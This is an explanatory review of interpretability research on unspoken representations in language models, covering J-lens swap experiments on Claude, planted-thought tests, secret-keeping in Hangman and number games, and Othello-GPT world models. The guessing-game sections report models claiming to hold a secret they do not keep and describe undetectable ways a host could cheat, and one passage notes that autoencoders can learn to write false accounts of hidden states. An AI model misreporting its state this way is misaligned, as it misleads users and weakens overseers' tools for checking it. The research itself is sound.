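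Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 show that later steps use whatever value they receive. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed the answer towards 70, which is 63 + 7, and replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model also seems to have merged "times" and "2" into one operation, since "doubled" appeared in the readout and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition outside the J-space.

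The model produces a series of separate results more than it refines one sketch. Someone refining a sketch keeps most of it at each step and changes a part. The model computes 42 from 21, but 21 is not a rough version of 42, and changing 21 after the model has used it makes no difference. The sum is still relevant to revision because it shows that a model can use one unwritten result to compute another, and then work from that one. It does this at a single token, within one forward pass, so the model's depth limits the number of steps.

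Refinement also seems to occur on a smaller scale. The representation that becomes 21 first resembles near misses such as 26 and 29, which suggests that the number becomes more exact over several layers. Refinement is clearer in a test with blended words, where the researchers filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it was close to one country or the other, and it switched between them abruptly as the proportions changed. Like the word "bank" in the fishing story, the blend is ambiguous at first, and successive layers resolve the ambiguity at the same token.

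### Swapping the unspoken step

The spider question is one of 50 *two-hop* prompts, in which the model has to identify something unnamed and then recall a fact about it. The researchers swapped the unnamed thing for another of the same kind and checked whether the model's top answer changed to match. It did in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A less interesting explanation for such results is that the vector for "ant" may happen to contain some "6", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" and swapping "8" for "6" should work in the same layers, but swaps of the unnamed thing took effect about 17% earlier. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads research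 on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind. Nanda reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In some prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well, but he still considers the less interesting explanation unlikely.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states at any layer. To find out how much it matters, the researchers took concept directions obtained without the J-lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately. They did this in one task where the model named an item from a category, such as a sport, and in another that used 90 two-hop prompts.

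| | Naming an item | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept's variance inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the part inside | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success meant that the new item reached the model's top five answers in the naming task and that the new answer ranked first in the two-hop task. The last row shows that the outside part has most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

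A single swap can change many answers. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Swaps between countries gave the answer for the new country in 42 of 48 cases. Swaps never worked for small numbers in questions about how numbers relate, even though they worked on 21 and 42 in the sum. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't align with the vectors for number words.

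In another example from the paper, the model completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to fit it, which is backward planning, as in the "rabbit" study. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a change to the whole line, but only the last two words change in the paper's example.

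This swap is weaker evidence of a stored plan than the "rabbit" study because the researchers applied it at every token. If the model derived "fight" again from "night" at each token, the swap would have replaced it each time, with the same result. In the "rabbit" study, a change at the line break alone was enough.

### What the model can do without the J-space

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was likely to say next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. When they did this across the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell to almost zero. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the model still wrote fluently, and it did about as well as before at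 answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage.

The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally.

A model can also use information without using its J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was in the readout for both tasks, so a word's presence there does not show that the model is using it for the task.

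Whether the length of a line enters the J-space depends on the task. The researchers used passages with lines of fixed width, like those in the earlier study of how Claude counts characters. When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke its lines in the right place with no numbers in the readout, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers also appeared when the model had to give only the first letter of the number, and the swap changed "F" to "S".

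A search for internal sketches therefore has to look beyond the J-space. The model uses the character count without writing it down, but the J-lens doesn't detect it unless the task requires the number itself. The same could be true of a room's layout if the model uses it only in some practised way.

### Asking the model what it is thinking of

Asking a model what it has in mind doesn't necessarily show that it had the idea before it had to answer. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was in the readout at the token directly before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". The model's answer therefore depends on the J-space, but the model may have picked a sport only when it had to name one.

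A second experiment leaves a longer gap between the idea and the model's report of it. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its hidden states. When they planted nothing but began the model's reply with a claim to have noticed a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", which had already appeared in the readout while the model was reading the question. They then added the vector for another word, such as "lightning", to the user's message. The model named that word in most trials, and it didn't say the word earlier in its reply.

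The experiment is good evidence that later tokens can use an unspoken concept stored at earlier ones. It is much weaker evidence that the model monitors its own states and recognises something foreign in them, because a J-lens vector is by construction a direction that makes a word more likely later on. A model that has to name some word could name the most available one, which seems to be what happened with the "elephant" guess.

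When Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence without thinking about something such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden idea usually appeared in the readout anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the same thing. The model may be registering its own lapse, or it may equally be reacting to an instruction that people are known to fail at, whether or not it has failed itself. The researchers call their interpretation speculative because they did not show that the lapse causes these words to appear.

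### A list of words and a scene

The J-lens has vectors only for single-token concepts. It can list "prompt" and "injection", but the reader has to recognise that they belong together. For "photosynthesis" it finds only the fragment "phot". At some positions the researchers can't make sense of the readout, and they can't tell whether it is noise or content they fail to recognise.

A more serious limitation for an internal sketch is that a readout is a list that doesn't show how its items are related. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight". The readout for the imagined room in the first section might be "table", "lamp" and "window" whether the lamp stands on the table or on the windowsill. The model may well represent such relations, in the J-space or elsewhere, but the J-lens can't show them. So the experiments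 with fruit and sums are evidence that a model can hold an unspoken *topic* or *value*, but not that it holds an arrangement of parts.

The researchers tried two extensions. The template lens builds vectors for about 12,700 common words of any length from the model's average state just before it would produce each word. It recovers "photosynthesis" whole, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. The oracle lens trains a model to propose short phrases whose vectors together approximate a hidden state. When Haiku 4.5 read a faulty computer program, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which is more than a list of words because it identifies the bug by relating an action to when it happens. On average, though, the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in the states, after some rescaling.

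*Natural language autoencoders* are designed to describe a hidden state fully. One model writes a text about the state, and a second model reconstructs the state from that text alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. The text can express relations that a list of words cannot. But because the two models train together, the first can learn to write false statements that still help the second reconstruct the state.

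Anthropic compared the J-lens with the autoencoder by giving them to an automated investigator, which judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. Four of the claims concerned planning in the "rabbit" couplet, and the investigator did about as well on these with either tool. Because the tools are quite different, the similar results support the account of a planned rhyme, but only modestly, since the researchers had used the autoencoder's results to decide which claims were true.

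In another transcript, the autoencoder found more than the J-lens did. A user writes in English about drinking vodka at night, and Claude answers in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model was already representing the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka", but the J-lens found nothing Russian at those early positions. Either the J-lens missed a real representation or the autoencoder's description was false. Changing the model's internal state and checking whether the language of the reply changes could help decide between these, but the comparison did not include such a test.

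### Carried along or fetched again

There is strong evidence that models use unspoken results within a single token, but what happens from one token to the next is much less clear. In the middle layers, the top word in the readout stays the same across neighbouring tokens more often than chance would predict. The model may be carrying the word along, or it may be producing the same word separately at each token because neighbouring tokens share context.

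The researchers also had the model read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two at any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones came in. When the list consisted of animals, nearly all 80 words in the animal family appeared in the readout after the first few, including animals the model had not read yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the items. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

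Some attention heads seem to specialise in moving J-space content between tokens. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in each readout remained, compared with 86% when the researchers switched off random heads. The model's success at naming a planted word fell from 54% to 9%. So later tokens depend on earlier tokens' J-space, at least for content that researchers have put there. But a head that copies "lightning" from the user's message when the model answers is retrieving a stored record rather than keeping the idea active in the meantime.

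The researchers expect this to be common. A transformer has no loop to keep an idea active, but attention lets it retrieve any earlier state that formed at a low enough layer. Human working memory fades within seconds unless people keep refreshing it. A model doesn't have to do this, so the researchers suggest that its J-space may change more abruptly from token to token than a person's thoughts do.

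Nanda's account of the J-space, in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, fits this. It describes the J-space as a working memory for intermediate results *during a forward pass*. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", before later text determines which of them it will need. At later tokens, it looks up the relevant one. The facts remain available without the model doing anything to maintain them.

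The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory that inspired the paper's title. In this theory, the brain makes selected information available to many of its systems at once through a "global workspace", and loops between brain areas keep that information active. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the near absence of such self-sustained activity a key difference between Claude and the brain. They see partial substitutes in the layers of a forward pass, which can act as successive moments, as in the silent sum, and in the words a model writes, which feed back into its next step. They also suspect that the 25 or so active words at a token may describe different aspects of a single object or scene. That would be closer to a sketch than 25 separate ideas would be, but the J-lens can't confirm it.

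Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test of maintenance, based on experiments in which people and animals must link two events across a gap. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey adapted it for Claude. The model is given sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap. We would expect this if the model held "violin" or "river" in its J-space across the gap. But "violin" is still in the text, so the model could also be looking it up at the end, and the removal might disrupt a long-distance lookup more than a short one.

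In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, make a distinction that is directly relevant to sketches. A model might have a *set* of representations that it can report and reason with, each arising and acting in its own way. Or these might form a *stream*, in which the current contents help determine what comes next and together make up an evolving representation of the situation. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for a set convincing and the evidence for a stream suggestive but incomplete. Their best example of earlier contents shaping later ones is the sum, where 21 leads to 42 and 42 to 49, all at a single token.

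## Keeping a secret choice fixed through a conversation

When Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the words "citrus fruits" stayed in the prompt, so the model could retrieve the idea again at any token. In contrast, a model hosting a game of "think of a number" says only that it has chosen one, so the number never appears in the text. If the model's later answers depend on a number it chose at the start, the choice has persisted. Consistent answers alone don't show this, because the model can produce them without choosing a number.

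### One game, two hosts

Suppose a player guesses a number between 1 and 10, and a host answers "higher", "lower" or "you got it". One host might choose 7 at the start and compare each guess with it. Another might choose no number and give any answer that leaves at least one number possible.

| Guess | Answer | Host who chose 7 | Numbers left for the host who chose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | higher | 7 is above 4 | 5 to 10 |
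| 8 | lower | 7 is below 8 | 5, 6 or 7 |
| 6 | higher | 7 is above 6 | 7 |
| 7 | you got it | 7 is correct | 7 |

The two conversations are identical, but an experimenter can tell the hosts apart by stopping after the second guess, making three copies of the conversation, and asking "Is it 5?" in one, "Is it 6?" in another and "Is it 7?" in the third. The host who chose 7 says yes only to 7. Nothing coordinates the other host's answers across the copies, so it may say yes to two of the numbers or to none.

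Even a host that hasn't chosen a number has to keep track of the range its answers allow. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 3 Fast failed to do this. The user asked it to think of a number between 1 and 100, then guessed 60, 41 and 70. The model answered "lower", "lower" and "higher", so its number had to be both below 41 and above 70.

Gemini 3 Thinking did choose a number, settling on 42 in its reasoning, and it correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again. According to Mozer and colleagues, the 42 was still in the model's input, so the model had failed to use a choice it had written down. They add that developers may have trained other models to avoid this particular mistake, because the example has been around since about 2020.

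### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of separate copies into a numerical test. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to $n$. In some conversations they then asked whether it was 1, in others whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 conversations for each number. An honest host who chooses before hearing the question must satisfy

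$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1.$$

For example, a host who chooses 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the other 40% will say yes in 60% of the conversations that ask about 7 and 40% of those that ask about 3, so these rates add up to 1. With ten numbers, the sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which means they said no to almost every guess. A model that has chosen nothing may favour "no" because any particular guess is probably wrong.

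A sum near 1 does not show that a model has chosen a number. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the sum was 1.09 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so the result with ten was probably a coincidence.

In a second game, GPT-4o had to think of an object and compare it with others in size, weight, hardness and so on. It contradicted itself within 250 questions in 86.5% of games. When Huang and colleagues named the object at every step and also supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions therefore probably don't come from failing to keep the object in mind, though Huang and colleagues conclude that this is the main problem.

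### Copying a game of Hangman

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), the model hosts the game and has to choose a secret word, while a simple program guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers make six copies of the conversation. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal the word. In each of the other five, they ask whether the word is a particular candidate. One candidate is the revealed word, and the other four also fit the letters so far. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the rest.

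They also used a Diagnosis Simulator, in which the secret is a medical condition and the program asks about symptoms. They ran 50 games for each combination of task, model and set-up.

The plain models had access only to the public conversation, because the researchers discarded the models' reasoning after each reply. In another set-up, the models also had access to all their earlier reasoning. In a third, the model had a private notepad, which a separate step rewrote after every turn. The table shows the percentage of games each model passed.

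| Model | Hangman: plain | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: notepad | Diagnosis: plain | Diagnosis: reasoning kept | Diagnosis: notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

In Hangman, the models did well when the word was somewhere in their input, so the plain models' failures can't come from trouble with the yes-or-no questions. In a rerun, GPT-OSS 120B with its reasoning kept scored 94 to 100% instead of 82%, so individual figures may be off by ten points or more. The plain model passed 8 to 18% of games in the same rerun, whether the researchers copied the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns.

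The diagnosis results are harder to interpret. Qwen3 32B scored below 20% in every set-up, so a lack of memory can't be its only problem. It often named the condition in the public conversation, which counts as a failure even if the model keeps the same condition throughout.

Models that kept the secret out of the conversation failed in several ways. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied every candidate, including the one it revealed in another copy of the conversation. GPT-OSS 120B did the same with diagnoses, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. In other games, a model denied the revealed word and confirmed a different one.

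A notepad helps only if the model uses it well. When Qwen3 32B had to decide when to update the notepad, its Hangman score fell from 92% to 12%. Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve parts of the conversation, and none scored above 14% in Hangman. The systems stored things like the player's guesses but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the public conversation. The researchers conclude that these systems perform no better than plain models, though one of them, Mem0, raised GPT-OSS 120B's score on diagnoses from 26% to 50%.

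Both successful set-ups store the secret as text that the player can't see, which is closer to a written plan than to an internal sketch. In one game, the notepad listed the word "planet", the player's guesses of d, a and t, and the five lives remaining. Notepads were typically under 100 tokens, while the alternative, storing the full reasoning, took up about ten times as much space.

### Which assistants keep their reasoning

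Baldelli and colleagues discarded the plain models' reasoning because chat services commonly did so. In November 2025, they also tried Hangman in the Gemini app, which shows a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini 3 first chose "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model answered no.

Many services have since changed their rules, at least for developers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the old rule for o3 and o4-mini, which was to discard reasoning after each turn. According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, GPT-5.6 models receive their available reasoning from earlier turns by default, and developers can enable the same behavior for GPT-6.1 Sol. Models released before GPT-5.6 still don't receive it by default.

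Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the Claude models that keep reasoning from all earlier turns: Opus from version 4.5, Sonnet from version 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and all the Fable and Mythos models. Older models keep only the reasoning from the current turn. Baldelli and colleagues also tested one of these older models, Sonnet 4.5. It first replied that it had a word, but under questioning it replied that it had none.

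A program can pass Gemini's reasoning from one turn to the next in encrypted form. Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to do this when Gemini 3 is calling tools but only recommends it for ordinary text replies, so a program that omits the reasoning during a guessing game gets no error message. Such an omission may explain why Mozer and colleagues describe Gemini's secret number, 42, as still in the input, while Baldelli and colleagues describe the secret word "GALAXY" as forgotten.

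It is less clear what consumer apps do with a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says only that Claude.ai handles reasoning for its users. Keeping the reasoning also helps only if the model writes its choice there. Current Claude models can skip reasoning on simple requests, and a request to think of a number may well count as simple.

### What the impossibility theorem excludes

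Baldelli and colleagues also argue that the plain models' failure is unavoidable. They call an agent *public-only* if its reply $y_t$ depends only on the public conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's new message, $x_t$:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t).$$

They then define two requirements. *Hidden-state consistency* means that every reply is the one the rules require for a single fixed secret $s$, $y_t = \mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. *Public underdetermination* means that the conversation also fits at least one other secret, until the rules leave only one. They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

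The proof compares two secrets that fit the same conversation. Suppose the board shows `_ _ a _ _ t`, which fits both "planet" and "quaint", and the player asks whether the word contains the letter e. The correct answer is yes for "planet" and no for "quaint". But the agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability in both and can't always be right.

Suppose an agent always uses the word "planet" when someone starts a game of Hangman. It stores nothing between turns. Before each reply, it reads the opening message and arrives at "planet" again. All its replies are correct for "planet", so it is consistent. The conversation doesn't reveal the word, because the board above also fits "quaint". This agent is public-only and meets both requirements, so the theorem is false as stated.

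The proof goes wrong by including a case that never occurs for this agent, in which the secret is "quaint". The argument does hold if the secret $S$ could still be either word given everything in the conversation, that is, if

$$P(S = \text{planet} \mid H_{t-1}) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P(S = \text{quaint} \mid H_{t-1}) > 0.$$

So the proof excludes a secret that an agent chooses independently of the transcript, for example by rolling a private die, but not one that the agent can derive from the transcript. A derived secret could still change from game to game if the agent based it on the exact wording of its first reply, which varies with random sampling. A player who knew the rule for deriving the word could work it out, but an ordinary player would not.

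The same distinction applies to a choice in a model's activations. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) argue in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that if a model decides on a number without writing it, the decision leaves no trace, because the tokens determine the key-value cache. That is true of a random choice, but if the network computes "planet" from the opening message, the cache can contain it.

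A plain chat interface therefore allows a perfect score on the Hangman test, so the scores of 2 to 12% are evidence about the models' behaviour, not only the interface's limits. The models have favourite words that could serve as derived secrets. GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". But a favourite helps only if the model arrives at it before every reply. A model that has already denied that the word contains an A, for example, can't reveal "planet" without contradicting itself. Ordinary training probably does little to reward such consistency.

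One result from Huang and colleagues comes close to a derived secret. When they made GPT-4o's sampling much less random, it answered yes in about 90% of the conversations where they asked about 7, in 8.5% of those where they asked about 6, and almost never for any other number. A host who habitually chose 7 would answer in much the same way, but nobody has tested whether GPT-4o would stick to 7 through a longer game.

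These studies examined only the models' answers. A model might represent a word when it announces that it has chosen one, then not use it later. An experimenter could test this by applying the J-lens to the announcement. If the lens shows "planet", the experimenter could replace that representation with another word's and see whether the later answers change.

### Five games of Bulls and Cows

Kocakir and Ugurdag tested a current voice assistant on Bulls and Cows. The host chooses a secret number with five different digits. After each guess, the host gives the number of correct digits in the right place, with a plus sign, and the number of correct digits in the wrong place, with a minus sign. If the secret is 12345, a guess of 12385 scores +4 and a guess of 45987 scores −2. The $9 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6 = 27{,}216$ possible numbers are few enough for a computer to check which ones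 still fit after every answer.

They played five games against ChatGPT Voice, in Turkish, on 26 November 2026. A program chose each guess at random from the numbers that fit all the answers so far. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have a number but contradicted itself, first between the fourth and seventh answers. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT answered +2. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one that conflicted with at least four of its own answers in four of the games, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten.

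To see how often a host must ignore its earlier answers to fail like this, Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated hosts that had no secret number. A host that always ignored its earlier answers contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. A host that respected them on 95% of turns still contradicted itself at some point in 12% of games. ChatGPT's record best matched a host that respects its earlier answers on about 30% of turns, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only five games.

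A host without a number would be impossible to detect from the course of a game if, for each answer, it picked a random number that fit its earlier answers and scored the guess as if that were the secret. Its games have the same statistics as an honest host's, and the simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either one. Such a host would usually fail the test with copied conversations, because it would pick a new number in each copy. A host can also cheat without contradicting itself by always giving the answer that rules out the fewest numbers, which raised the average to 8.37 guesses.

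The ChatGPT games are weaker evidence than the Hangman tests that the model holds no secret. Scoring a guess means comparing five digits, and Kocakir and Ugurdag didn't check whether ChatGPT Voice can do this when it is told the secret number. In one game it answered +1−3 five times in a row, so it may not have been scoring the guesses.

Their proposed remedy, *Commit-Score-Reveal*, takes both the number and the scoring away from the model. Before the first guess, a server draws a number $s$ and a long random string $\rho$, and publishes a fingerprint of the two:

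$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\rho \,\|\, s).$$

Finding another number and string with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the server can't change the number later. The random string prevents the player from finding the number by computing the fingerprints of all 27,216 possibilities. During the game, ordinary code scores each guess, and the model only reports the result. At the end, the server reveals $s$ and $\rho$, and the player's device checks that they give the published fingerprint. Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet tested this with an assistant. The number would stay fixed whatever the model did, because the server stores it and the model can't access it until the game ends.

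## Boards, scenes and estimates read from hidden states

A sketch has several parts and relations between them, unlike a secret word or number, which is a single item. Board games are a convenient place to look for a sketch because a short program can compute the true position after every move, and researchers can compare that position with a model's hidden states.

### A board learned from lists of moves

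In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without games that start with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

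The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each board square from the hidden states. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Small nonlinear networks had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because they were trained to label pieces as black or white. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, linear probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy.

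To test whether the model uses this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the colour of one square in the hidden states at the latest move, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the two differed by 2.7 moves on average. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test by adding the probe's direction for the new colour, and the difference fell to 0.1. So the model represents a board position that never appears in its text, and uses it to predict moves.

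Editing a single layer was not enough, because attention in the next layer brought in unedited information from earlier moves and partly restored the original board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore had to repeat the edit in every later layer. The model evidently keeps using information from earlier moves as it computes the board.

### One board or many local rules

Some evidence suggests that the model produces its board with a large collection of local rules rather than a general procedure for flipping discs. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule ignores the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and higher layers then have to correct it. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*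 (2025) automated the search for such neurons.

A model could have both local rules and a board, since many neurons can contribute to one stored position. For a sketch, the coherence of that position matters more than whether the model also uses local rules. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a model with a coherent board should allow the same next moves after both. It should also distinguish between sequences that lead to different boards.

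*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) ran both tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well. The version trained on championship games did poorly. When two openings led to the same board, it usually failed to treat them alike. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the championship version also produces mostly invalid games if even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones.

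The championship version was a weaker model. It was trained on about 112,000 games instead of 20 million, its top move was illegal 5% of the time, and nonlinear probes misread at least 9% of its squares. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of expert play from that of less data. But ordinary text probably resembles expert games more than random ones, because people write only a tiny share of the sentences that grammar allows. The same paper gave large language models a logic puzzle, which most of them could solve when it was fully specified. None scored above 40% on treating equivalent descriptions alike, or above 60% on telling different ones apart.

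Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the idea of an internal board. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that the models learned very similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that needs no labelled boards. The board is therefore not specific to one network. But their result doesn't answer the objection about coherence, because even if the board can be read from a model's hidden states after every opening, the model can still respond differently to two routes to the same position.

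Even the version trained on random games doesn't rely on its board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often has the legal moves right in a lower layer than the one where all 64 squares become correct. They suggest that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still changed its moves at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts. Its errors also increase as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves reached 7.1% by move 58.

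### From move 19 to move 20

*MetaOthello* (2026), which defines a family of Othello-like games, describes each game partly by an update rule, $U$, that takes a move and a board and gives the next board. For move 20,

$$B_{20} = U(m_{20}, B_{19}).$$

A model that computed each board position from the previous one would be revising its board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that updates its representation as the world changes. Nanda and colleagues deny that it does so one move at a time, because applying the changes in sequence would take about 60 layers and the model has eight. But they found that the model represents which discs have just flipped, which is most of the difference between one board and the next.

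Othello-GPT can compute at least a rough board directly from the list of moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board even from a version with a single layer, where attention can read only the moves, not earlier boards. Occupied squares are easy to identify this way because, apart from the four in the centre, a square is occupied if and only if it appears in the list. In the full model, a probe identifies empty squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention. Working out the colours takes more layers. A probe for the whole board is right for 90.9% of squares at the lowest layer tested and 99.6% six layers later.

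Earlier boards probably account for part of this improvement. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposes that attention copies each square's colour from the boards that the layer below computed at roughly the last ten moves. Attention gives more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the square changed colour. In one game, square D3 turned black at move 16, but at move 18 a low layer wrongly computed it as white. At move 19, attention gave most weight to the board from move 16 and set the square back to black.

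Across 64,000 games, a simple version of this account predicted 82% of the colours that attention produced for occupied squares, and up to 97% in some parts of the network. The author calls it a rough approximation. The author also tried to explain the next step, in which the MLPs flip the trapped discs, but failed. Keeping only the neurons that seemed to follow the relevant rule worked no better than removing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. The author takes this as mild evidence against the local-rules view, but tested only one type of rule.

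If this account is right, the board at move 20 draws on both the move list and older boards. The finished board at move 19 forms too high in the network to be the starting point, so each layer combines rough drafts from several earlier moves. This would be a partial revision. Like the associative algorithm, it uses older states without going through every state in between, but it averages overlapping drafts, whereas the algorithm joins separate stretches of the sequence. However, the evidence comes mostly from matching patterns in the network, and the edits described above changed only the latest position. A stronger test would alter the drafts at moves 10 to 19, leave the move list unchanged, and check whether the board at move 20 shows the same change.

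### Scenes described in sentences

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, so its board may be weak evidence of how an ordinary language model represents a room. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.2-3B using short descriptions of where objects are, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. The descriptions combined 61 objects with six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly from the hidden state at the last token before the full stop.

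The hidden states also had some of the geometry of real space. The researchers reduced the layer 24 states to the few dimensions along which they varied most. In those dimensions, the direction for "below" was within 12 degrees of the exact opposite of "above", and the directions for diagonal relations, such as "above and right", were on average within 6 degrees of the sum of their parts. In the full hidden state these angles grew to 63 and 67 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. "Left" and "right" were an exception, at 15 degrees from exact opposites even in the full state. The spatial pattern therefore occupies a small part of the hidden state.

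Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by steering it with the direction for one relation and checking whether the output contained the word for that relation. They conclude that the model does use them. But the prompt already contains the relation as a word, so the probes may have detected the word "above" rather than an arrangement of objects, and the steering may have made that word more likely without moving any object. If the model held a scene, moving the cup below the table should also change where the book is relative to the table. The study's definition of a scene includes only fixed positions, so it excludes such changes.

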